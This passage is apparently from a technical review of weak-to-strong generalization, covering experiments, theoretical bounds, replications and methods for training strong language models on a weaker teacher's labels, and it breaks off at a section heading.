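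*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same practical advice on theoretical grounds, that the teacher should be accurate and well calibrated and the student should not train for too long. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) predicts that, in one regime, a student does well when trained on a moderate number of weak labels but imitates its teacher when trained on many more. A developer with unlimited text to label may therefore get a worse student by using all of it.

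Without correct labels, it is hard to tell when the student stops learning the task and starts learning the teacher's errors. The developer can measure how often the student agrees with the teacher on new examples, but agreement can rise in either case. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with it on 80. The student gets 90 right if the 20 disagreements are all on questions the teacher got wrong, but only 50 if they are all on questions the teacher got right.

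Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data, however much there is, whether training on a teacher's labels will improve the student. Their result holds at least for students whose predictions are linear in their training labels and are judged by squared error. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the unseen truth differs. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear in this sense, but there is no obvious reason why that would supply the information that unlabelled data lacks. Correct labels do resolve the question, and Li and Cai find that the number needed does not have to grow with the size of the student's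 internal representation.

Stopping training when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaks is a partial remedy. On language tasks, this raised PGR by roughly 5 points, compared with 15 for stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaks.

Agreement is more informative if the developer knows the teacher's accuracy, for example from a few hundred correct labels. A student that agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right must be copying some of its errors. Burns and colleagues found such high agreement on all three kinds of task under plain fine-tuning. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly on examples the teacher got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on.

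A student that has copied errors may still have learned more than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the base model's internal activations scored 72% on average. The same kind of classifier scored 78% when the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. This second classifier also clearly beat the weakly trained student's own answers. A developer with some correct labels could therefore fine-tune the model on weak labels first, then use the correct ones to train a linear classifier on its activations.

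### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be. One is imitation saliency, their term for how easily the student can predict its supervisor. A future model pretrained on human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so if people supervise it, it can easily fit their labels by answering as a person would. The models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting a smaller language model.

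The results partly support this. Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them and received the same instruction to do so. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports a similar but weaker trend, with agreement under plain training falling from 0.90 to 0.87 as students grow. The trend may not continue indefinitely, since it may only occur because a small model's mistakes are unfamiliar to a large one, and human mistakes won't be.

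Burns and colleagues tested this by varying how easy the errors were to copy while keeping the labels equally accurate. They first trained linear classifiers on a model's internal representations of science questions. The student gained little when the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, because it could reproduce the teacher exactly, but it did far better than its labels when the errors were random flips. In fine-tuning, they flipped the labels on the longest prompts, which gave the student an easy pattern to learn, and it overfitted to these errors much faster than to a real weak model's errors.

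In the most extreme version, each question ended with a sentence stating the teacher's answer, followed by a request for the student's opinion. Under plain fine-tuning, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although several tasks still showed real gains.

This is a harsher test than using a human supervisor, since the student only had to read the label, not predict it. Still, I don't expect a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.8 with a small model as supervisor to stay that high with a supervisor the student can simulate well. A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness unless we also know how its errors look to the student.

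### Pretraining leakage

The other concern is pretraining leakage, the contamination described earlier. GPT-4's pretraining text very likely includes simple science questions like those in one of the datasets, along with good answers written by people. The student has then already been trained on good examples of the task, and the weak labels only have to elicit that ability. For abilities beyond any human's, the pretraining text would contain no such examples.

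Burns and colleagues report one experiment without this leakage. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two student models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They trained only a linear classifier on top of each student. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The smaller student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger reached 64.2%, against 74.9%. Those are PGRs of 58% and 42%, so a student can beat its teacher on a task for which it never saw ground-truth labels. But DINO's training already encourages something close to object recognition, which is very different from judging complicated code.

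Later work makes the dependence on pretraining clearer. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their teachers. The ability appeared fairly abruptly during pretraining, and it correlated with how far the model represented high-level concepts as simple directions in its activations.

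This shows that size alone doesn't let a student correct its teacher. It doesn't settle whether leakage contributes, because a later checkpoint has both better general representations and more exposure to text resembling the test. Separating the two would require models pretrained on data with the relevant material removed. Yao and colleagues limit their claim to language models and note that theorists have found gains without pretraining under particular assumptions.

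*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) distinguishes knowledge that fine-tuning adds from knowledge the model already had, though it isn't a weak-to-strong study. The task was to match biological terms to their identifiers in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions. After fine-tuning on some of the pairs, the model began to get a few unseen ones right. Most of these involved the 40 terms for which it had shown signs of latent knowledge before fine-tuning. Improvement on the other 338 was negligible.

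Catalogue numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't infer an unseen one from the others. Training on a skill such as checking a proof might well generalize further. For facts, though, the result fits the pessimistic reading that training on some examples helps with others when the model already has the knowledge.

### Replications and improved methods

Groups outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found consistent gains on 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. It also tried to increase the gains by changing the loss, using methods based on internal activations, and training a strong model on a strong model's labels, but the results were generally negative. Only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines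 AI Oversight* repeated the experiment on 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the original tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. It attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, because the teacher has learned the task and the student has knowledge that the teacher lacks.

Those experiments did not show what happens when the test data differ from the training data, as they usually do in deployment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this on text classification. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets.

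| Method | Llama, 1B teacher and 8B student | Qwen, 0.5B teacher and 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher alone | 68.2% | 66.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.6% (11%) | 67.7% (30%) |
| Confidence loss | 68.2% (0.5%) | 67.1% (18%) |
| Bootstrapping | 68.6% (11%) | 67.8% (33%) |
| RAVEN, with three weak teachers | 71.1% (75%) | 70.2% (86%) |
| Strong ceiling | 72.2% | 70.8% |

The confidence loss, which did well in the original experiment, was worse than plain fine-tuning for both pairs. RAVEN, the paper's proposed method, recovered most of the gap. It used three teachers, but a simple ensemble of three reached PGRs of only 7% and 29%, so having more teachers alone doesn't explain the result. The gap is only about 4 points of accuracy, so RAVEN's gain of 3 to 4 points over a single teacher is useful but more modest than a PGR of 86% may suggest.

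Reward models have a similar weakness. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on preference labels from teachers of 1 to 2 billion parameters, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another. Another student, trained with the confidence loss, had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset but did slightly worse than its teacher elsewhere. Its PGR was so high because the ceiling was barely above the teacher, which makes the figure almost useless for judging the student.

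Their explanation is that fine-tuning on one dataset drags the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

$$L=L_{\text{weak}}+\lambda D$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the usual loss on the teacher's labels, $D$ is the average squared difference between the two models' activations on the replies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. By default the penalty applies only to the last layer. After training, the developer discards the frozen copy.

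For one student trained on UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset, ANCHOR raised the student's lead over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. A Qwen student trained on another helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, beat its teacher by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback but fell 2.61 points short of it on Anthropic's data.

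Burns and colleagues found no benefit from restricting how far the weights could move, but they tested on data resembling the training data. ANCHOR's clearest advantage is on other datasets, so the two results need not conflict. A developer who tests only on held-out examples from the same source could easily discard a method that would have helped in practice.

Other work selects among the weak labels before training. *DC-W2S* (2026) does this for process reward models in biology, which score the individual steps of an argument. It looks for a high-value subset of the noisy labels, based partly on where each example lies relative to the boundary between correct and incorrect.

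### Searching for methods automatically

The largest reported improvement is from Wen and colleagues, whose AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat preference task, while the human researchers reached 0.23. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

Giving each agent a different starting direction, even a vague one, mattered a lot. Without different directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human figure.

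Most of the simpler methods use what the strong model already knows to decide how much to trust each weak label.

- **A curriculum (PGR 0.68).** The student trains for two epochs on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then for three on all of them at half the learning rate.
- **Selection by overlap (0.75).** The student trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit its own internal representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label.
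- **Corrected labels (0.78).** The untrained student first compares each pair of replies, under several phrasings and in both orders. A statistical model estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, and Bayes' rule combines the two opinions into a new label. After training on these labels, the student's improved predictions feed into another round of correction.
- **Consistency (0.93).** The method looks for a direction in the student's activations that seems to track the truth, and gives more weight to examples on which it agrees with the teacher. It then adjusts the student towards answers that are confident and don't change when the two replies swap places.

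Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 that consistency might be a sign of good generalisation that needs no correct labels, and the last of these methods applies this idea fairly directly. The PGRs deserve some suspicion because the agents had unlimited access to test scores. The method that worsened performance on code in the transfer test relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much poorer on code than on mathematics. Reliance on these predictions also limits the confidence loss.

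Wen and colleagues report in their technical post that the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which gained only half a point, used the corrected-labels method (PGR 0.78). Anthropic describes it in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but the method with a PGR of 0.97 seems not to have had a production trial. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the researchers asked the base model to choose between replies with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They had not yet tried letting the model reason before choosing.

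## When the student corrects its teacher instead of copying it

The experiments show that students can beat weak teachers, but they don't establish when to expect this. Theorists have looked for conditions that make a teacher's mistakes harder to learn than its correct answers. Most of their proofs concern simple models, often a single layer trained on top of a frozen network. The proofs are therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting how much a large language model will gain.

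### Errors that differ between teachers

Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

If eleven teachers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many teachers there are. Voting lowers accuracy when independent teachers are usually wrong. With three who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

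A student can take this vote without anyone counting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a student trained on answers from $k$ experts, with each answer coming from an expert picked at random. With unlimited data, the student learns the average of their distributions:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

If the student then samples its answers from this average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. It can if it picks its most probable answer instead. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. The closer the temperature is to zero, the more strongly the model favours its most probable answers.

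Even a single expert can be enough if its errors are random. Suppose a chess player with 20 legal moves deliberately plays the best one 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 20. The player then plays the best move 43% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities and always picks the most likely move will play the best move every time.

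A student can also outperform its teachers when they are experts in different subjects. Suppose each of two experts is always right on one half of the questions and guesses at random among four answers on the other half, so that both score 62.5%. On every question, the average of their answer probabilities is 62.5% for the right answer and 12.5% for each wrong one. A student that learns this average and picks the most likely answer is always right.

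Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of around 1500. Lowering the temperature improved the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that averaging mainly removes occasional blunders.

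The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to less varied data, and the moves in common positions did vary less as the rating limit rose. However, the first two models also levelled off at around 1500, so that may be roughly the limit for a model of this size with this training. Training a larger model on the same games would help to distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers claim only that the models removed errors, not that they found ideas their players lacked.

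The result transfers poorly to a single weak language model that always gives its most probable label, because its mistakes aren't random. Adding more weak models helps only if they get different questions wrong. In the text-classification experiments described earlier, an ensemble of three weak teachers did no better than one, which is consistent with their mostly sharing the same mistakes.

A developer can check whether two teachers' errors are independent by counting how often both are wrong on the same question, using about 200 correctly labeled questions. If each teacher is 70% accurate and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 9% of questions. If both are wrong on 25%, they share most of their errors and voting will add little. When there are more than two possible answers, it also matters whether the teachers give the same wrong answer.

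### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

A single teacher with consistent errors can still be useful if it labels similar examples correctly. Suppose a teacher labels every film review containing "horrible" as negative. It will mislabel "The monsters are horrible and I loved every minute", but may correctly label a paraphrase that replaces "horrible" with "incredible". A student that gives both sentences the same label can't match the teacher on both. If the teacher labels most such paraphrases correctly, the student fits the labels best by labeling the original correctly too.

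Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They call the effect pseudolabel correction, a pseudolabel being a label from a model or a rule instead of from a trusted source. Their theorem treats each true label separately, and has three ingredients:

- **The teacher's error rate, $\alpha$.** It must be below one half among the examples with that true label.
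- **Robustness.** The student gives an example and its neighbours, such as its paraphrases, the same label.
- **Expansion.** Let $G$ be the examples the teacher labels correctly and $B$ those it gets wrong. Take any set $U$ of examples in $G$ on which some possible student is robust and right. If $U$ makes up more than a fraction $q$ of $G$, its neighbours $N(U)$ must cover enough of $B$:

$$P(N(U)\mid B)>c\,P(U\mid G)$$

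A large $c$ means that the teacher's mistakes have many correctly labelled neighbours. If $q$ is small enough and the student fits the weak labels reasonably well, the student's true error is at most

$$d+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

where $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher and $r$ is the share of examples on which it isn't robust. For a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time and a fully robust student that disagrees with it 15% of the time, $c=0.6$ gives a bound of 17%. With $c=0.8$ the bound is 11%, and with $c=0.2$ it is 29%, which guarantees no improvement.

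A second theorem covers examples that the teacher doesn't label at all, such as reviews that contain neither of its keywords. Lang and colleagues call success on these examples coverage expansion. It requires the unlabelled examples to have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled ones. For a fully robust student, the error on the unlabelled examples is then at most the larger of $q$ and

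$$\frac{d-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, $d=0.15$ and $c=0.6$, this is about 8%. It is lower than the 17% for labelled examples because the second theorem assumes more about the neighbours. Both theorems also have versions with a more realistic assumption, that the student gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours.

The experiment used film reviews from IMDb. The teacher counted "incredible" and "horrible" in each review, chose the label matching the more frequent word, and abstained on ties. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 generated the neighbours. The table covers the reviews the teacher labelled.

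| True label | Measured $c$ | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement with teacher | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected its teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as bounds from a tighter version of the theorem suggested. It disagreed with its teacher far more often on positive reviews, where it gained nothing, so the amount of disagreement was a poor guide here to whether it had corrected the teacher. On reviews without a weak label, its error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, both well below the error of random guessing.

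The student's features also matter. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on the same two words, reproduce the teacher exactly and learn nothing about other reviews.

This is a small test, with one dataset and a two-word teacher. Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ with a heuristic search, because finding the exact value appears computationally intractable, and they needed true labels to separate the teacher's mistakes from its correct answers. A developer can do a rougher version by taking 100 examples that the teacher gets wrong, paraphrasing each several times, and measuring how often the teacher labels the paraphrases correctly. If it almost never does, this mechanism has few correct labels to draw on. Checking whether the student gives paraphrases the same label requires no correct labels.

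Coverage expansion is also a reason to discard doubtful labels, since a student may still do well on similar examples it wasn't trained on. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes training a small network on labelled data to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each weak label is correct. The student then trains on the labels that seem reliable. This filtering carries a risk, because models trained only on easy puzzles in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment got no better at hard ones. A developer should therefore test the student separately on the kinds of example the filter removes.

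### Mistakes the student cannot represent

A student will also fail to copy a mistake if no setting of its adjustable numbers can reproduce it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use this to calculate a guaranteed gain. Their student predicts a number, such as the solubility of a molecule, and they measure the distance $d(f,g)$ between two sets of predictions by the average squared difference. The theorem makes three assumptions:

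- The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer.
- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the available function closest to the teacher.

The student's error is then at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement, which the researchers call the misfit:

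$$d(\text{student},\text{truth})\le d(\text{teacher},\text{truth})-d(\text{student},\text{teacher})$$

An example in the plane shows why. Each point stands for a complete set of predictions, and squared distance stands for error. The truth is at (3,0) and the teacher at (4,2), so the teacher's error is $1^2+2^2=5$. If the student can only choose points on the horizontal axis, it lands on (4,0), the nearest point to the teacher. Its error is 1 and its disagreement with the teacher is 4. These add up to the teacher's error of 5 by Pythagoras' theorem, because the angle at the student is 90 degrees. For other convex sets that contain the truth, this angle is at least 90 degrees, so the student's improvement over the teacher can exceed the disagreement.

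The student has lost the vertical part of the teacher's error and kept the horizontal part, which it can represent. Training the student again on its own labels changes nothing, because the nearest point on the axis to (4,0) is (4,0). A further gain would need new information or a different set of available functions.

A more accurate teacher can therefore produce a less accurate student. A teacher at (5,0) has an error of 4, less than the first teacher's 5, but the student copies it exactly and so also has an error of 4. A teacher at (3,10) has an error of 100, yet its student has an error of 0. Li and Cai prove that choosing or weighting teachers by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best choice, measured by how far the student's error exceeds the lowest it could achieve.

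#### When the truth lies outside the student's reach

The second assumption matters most in practice. In the next table, the teacher stays at (4,2) and the student at (4,0), and only the truth moves.

| Truth | Teacher's error | Student's error | Disagreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (3,1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (3,2) | 1 | 5 | 4 | −4 |

In the last row, the teacher was right about the vertical position, which the student can't represent. A developer without correct labels would see the same teacher, student and disagreement in all three rows.

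For a student that projects onto a flat set like this axis, Li and Cai give the exact gain:

$$\text{gain}=E_{\text{filtered}}-A$$

$E_{\text{filtered}}$ is the part of the teacher's squared error that the student can't represent, and $A$ is the lowest error the student could reach with correct labels. In the three rows, the gain is 4 − 0, 1 − 1 and 0 − 4.

If $D$ is the disagreement and $A$ is the floor, the formula implies that the gain is at least $D-2\sqrt{DA}$ whenever $D$ is larger than $A$. Training on the weak labels is therefore certain to help if the disagreement is more than four times the floor. A smaller disagreement doesn't mean that training will hurt. A developer can measure the disagreement on unlabelled data and estimate the floor by training the same final layer on correct labels, though noise in those labels will make the floor look higher than it is. The rule applies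 only to squared error, frozen features and a final linear layer without regularisation.

#### Does disagreement predict the gain?

Charikar and colleagues compared disagreement and gain in several experiments. In one, they trained small networks on 100 artificial tasks. In another, the student was a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the teachers were 2-layer networks of various widths with much less pretraining. They also used essay scores and French reviews of public services. The gain was close to the disagreement in nearly all of these tests.

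The simple inequality does not always hold for individual teachers. On Lipop, a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the students of all eight teachers exceeded the error it allows by 0.04 to 0.17. On ESOL, a solubility dataset, the calculated limit on the error was negative for four teachers, but a squared error can't be negative. The researchers infer that the extra error terms in their more general theorem aren't negligible. Those terms account for the truth lying outside the student's set and for the number of weak labels being finite.

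The researchers also used the theorem to choose between teachers, picking the one with the smallest difference between its error and its disagreement with the student. The chosen teacher produced the best of the eight students on Lipop and ESOL, but only the fourth best on FreeSolv, which concerns how strongly molecules interact with water. The rule's practical value is unclear, because measuring the teacher's error requires correct labels, and a developer could use the same labels to measure each student's error directly.

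When Charikar and colleagues swapped the weak and strong networks, the student did worse than its teacher by an amount that matched their disagreement. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data. The larger network then had worse features than the smaller one, so a developer can't assume that the larger of two models is the strong one. To check directly, a developer can train a final layer on each model's frozen features with the same correct labels and compare the results.

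### From squared error to probabilities

Language models are usually trained on probabilities, not squared errors. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar inequality for classification, again for a convex set that contains the truth. The disagreement is now a KL divergence, and the student's probabilities come first:

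$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{truth},\text{student})\le \mathrm{CE}(\text{truth},\text{teacher})-\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy. The student has to minimise that same divergence, known as reverse KL. Ordinary training on a teacher's probabilities minimises forward KL, whose first argument is the teacher's distribution.

Suppose a student can't tell two questions apart, so it must give both the same probability of "yes". The right probability is 60% for both, but the teacher gives 90% for one and 50% for the other. Minimizing the reverse KL to the teacher brings the student to 75%. The average KL divergence from the truth is 0.166 for the teacher and 0.054 for the student. The difference, 0.112, exactly equals the average reverse KL between student and teacher.

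Ordinary training would lead the student to 70%, the teacher's average, and reduce the divergence further, to 0.023, even though the theorem doesn't cover that method. The remaining error comes from the teacher's overconfidence. If the teacher's probabilities for the two questions had averaged 60%, the student would have been exactly right. This helps explain the advice in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to use a well-calibrated teacher, meaning one that is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. A developer can check calibration by grouping a few hundred labelled examples by the teacher's confidence and comparing that confidence with the teacher's accuracy in each group. Ideally, this is done within each topic, since overconfidence on one topic can cancel out underconfidence on another.

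A standard classification layer doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption, because the average of two such layers usually isn't another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ layers, which adds an error term that disappears as $k$ grows. With 100 layers, the disagreement tracked the gain closely on their language and image datasets. The gain is a reduction in cross-entropy, which doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. For example, a student whose confidence in a wrong answer drops from 95% to 70% has a lower loss but still gets the answer wrong.

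These guarantees become more precise slowly as weak labels are added. Some error terms in Charikar and colleagues' theorem shrink inversely with the fourth root of the number of labels, so 100 times as many labels make them about a third as large. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) proves a version for reverse KL in which they shrink inversely with the square root, so the same increase makes them a tenth as large. Another term depends on how far the truth is from anything the student can represent, and more weak labels don't reduce it.

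### Mistakes the student learns slowly

A student may be able to represent its teacher's mistakes but learn them only weakly or late. Ridge regression is the simplest example. It adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients of low-variance features most. If features are uncorrelated, a feature with variance $s$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the contribution it would make to the prediction without the penalty.

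Suppose the horizontal feature in the earlier picture has a variance of 10 and the vertical one a variance of 0.1, with $\lambda=1$. The student keeps 91% of the teacher's horizontal position and 9% of its vertical one, so the teacher's (4,2) becomes about (3.64, 0.18). With the truth at (3,0), the error falls from 5 to 0.44. With ridge regression, unlike projection, training the student again on its own labels changes its predictions further. The error falls to 0.09 after the second round and almost to zero after the third, but after ten rounds the predictions have shrunk too far and the error is back up to 2.1.

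*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moniri and Hassani (2025) attribute a student's success to this kind of compensation for a teacher with too little regularisation. If the teacher is already well regularised, more shrinkage can do harm. For example, a teacher at (2.8, 0.1) has an error of 0.05, and the same ridge penalty raises the student's error to 0.21. The developer can compare several penalties on a small set of correct labels. Burns and colleagues found no significant gain from weight decay, a similar penalty, but they applied it to whole networks.

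Stopping early has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues study linear regression by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example. Features with a large variance are learned quickly and those with a small variance slowly. In a simplified version, the student has learned this fraction of the teacher's value for a feature after $t$ steps:

$$1-(1-\eta s)^t$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each step. If $\eta s$ is 0.1 for one feature and 0.001 for another, the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second after 50 steps. After 5,000 steps it has learned over 99% of both. If the teacher's noise is mostly in the slow features, the student does best when it stops early.

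This could explain why Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall in large students. But rare skills may also depend on slow features, in which case stopping early would filter them out along with the noise. An overall score could hide that loss, so the developer should compare checkpoints separately on common and rare types of problem.

Limiting the number of weak labels can also keep a student from copying its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student can beat a teacher of the same capacity even without a ridge penalty or early stopping, and finds that this depends on using an intermediate number of weak labels. If a linear teacher has 100 coefficients, for example, 100 independent examples are enough for a student of the same form to recover all of them, including the wrong ones. With fewer examples,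 the student can't copy the teacher fully. The paper cites a similar pattern in large-scale distillation studies, where the gain eventually disappeared as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew, even with a large difference in capacity.

The right number of weak labels depends on the models and the task. To see whether the gain has peaked, one can train students on, say, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 weak labels and score each student on the same correct labels. Each run should finish its own learning-rate schedule, so that differences in score reflect the number of labels and not the effect of stopping early.

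### What changes in full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a whole language model violates most of the assumptions behind the misfit theorem. The set of available functions isn't convex, the features change during training, and training usually stops before reaching the best fit. A large student can also represent most of a small teacher's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that the results hold slightly beyond the cases the proofs cover. Charikar and colleagues added a nonlinear function after the final layer, which made the set of functions the student could learn non-convex. The gain still matched the disagreement between student and teacher for all three nonlinear functions they tried. But they kept the earlier layers frozen, and the largest student in their language experiments had 335 million parameters, so these tests are very different from fine-tuning a current language model.

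Wu and colleagues defend linear models by pointing to earlier work in which fine-tuning a large language model behaved approximately like regression on fixed features. This approximation becomes less useful as the features change more. Le and colleagues' ANCHOR method, which penalises such changes, often helped on datasets that the student had not trained on. That fits the theory, but the method may have helped for other reasons.

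A developer can test how much the choice of which weights to train matters by training two students on the same weak labels, updating only a new final layer in the first and all the weights in the second. If only the first student beats the teacher, full fine-tuning is probably copying errors that the frozen features would have filtered out. If only the second does, the task probably needs features that aren't readily available in the pretrained model.

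Recent theory has begun to account for features that change during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on linear models and on assumed differences between the student's and teacher's features, and studies how the student could outperform its teacher as nonlinear networks learn. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a two-layer student that queries a weaker teacher specialised in one task, and derives how training on the teacher's answers draws out knowledge the student already has.

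That second analysis assumes that pretraining has already taught the student which directions in its input matter for each task. Yao and colleagues' experiments make this plausible for well-trained language models, since students from early pretraining checkpoints failed to beat their teachers. For a new task, this is the assumption a developer most needs to test, for example by training a linear classifier on the student's activations before it trains on the weak labels, using 100, 300 and 1,000 correct labels. If the classifier's accuracy is high with 100 labels, the pretrained features probably suit the task, and weak labels may be enough to elicit what the student knows. If accuracy stays near chance even with 1,000, these theorems give little reason to expect a weak teacher to supply what is missing.

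## Using a weaker teacher's text, probabilities or criticism

Besides labeling examples, a weak model can write out its reasoning, assign a probability to every possible next token, or comment on the student's own attempt. Each of the five studies below uses one of these richer signals. In all five, the student also learns from something other than the weak model, which may account for part of any gain.

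| What the weak model supplies | In what sense it is weak | Other signals in the training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Smaller, and in some pairs no better at the task | A checker; the student's own knowledge |
| Next-token probabilities during pretraining | Smaller, or trained on less text | Real text |
| Probabilities early in training only | Lower score | Correct labels |
| An old checkpoint's predictions | An earlier version of the student | Example solutions |
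| Criticism of the student's answers | Smaller | A checker; the student's own knowledge |

### Worked solutions

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained large models on solutions that smaller models had written to mathematics problems. Their 2025 preprint describes the procedure:

1. Take a small model that has already been through reinforcement learning with a checker.
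2. Have it write one long solution to each of the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.
3. Keep all the solutions, or only those with the correct final answer.
4. Fine-tune a larger model on them with ordinary SFT.

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest of which was specialised for mathematics. The table gives average scores across four mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the same student's score after its own reinforcement learning.

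| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only | Direct reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

When only correct solutions were used, the 7B student finished 19.9 points above its teacher and 1.4 points above the score from direct reinforcement learning. The other two teachers were weaker than their students only in size. Each outscored its untrained student by about 15 points, and after training the students finished 2.7 and 5.1 points above their teachers.

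The paper's headline claim, that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning, is based on the 7B student's MATH score. That score rose from 60.2 to 79.0, compared with 80.2 for direct reinforcement learning. The preprint also reports an average recovery of 141% over the five tests, but that figure is much less meaningful because GPQA inflates it. The teacher and the ceiling were only 2.5 points apart on GPQA, so the recovery there was 300%. Without GPQA, the average is 101%.

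Like PGR, the recovery figure ignores the student's starting score. When the 7B student was trained on all the solutions from a 0.5B teacher that scored 32.2 on MATH, its score fell from 60.2 to 52.0, yet the preprint reports this as a 41% recovery. Training on only the correct solutions raised the student's score from 60.2 to 69.2.

#### Does the reasoning have to be right?

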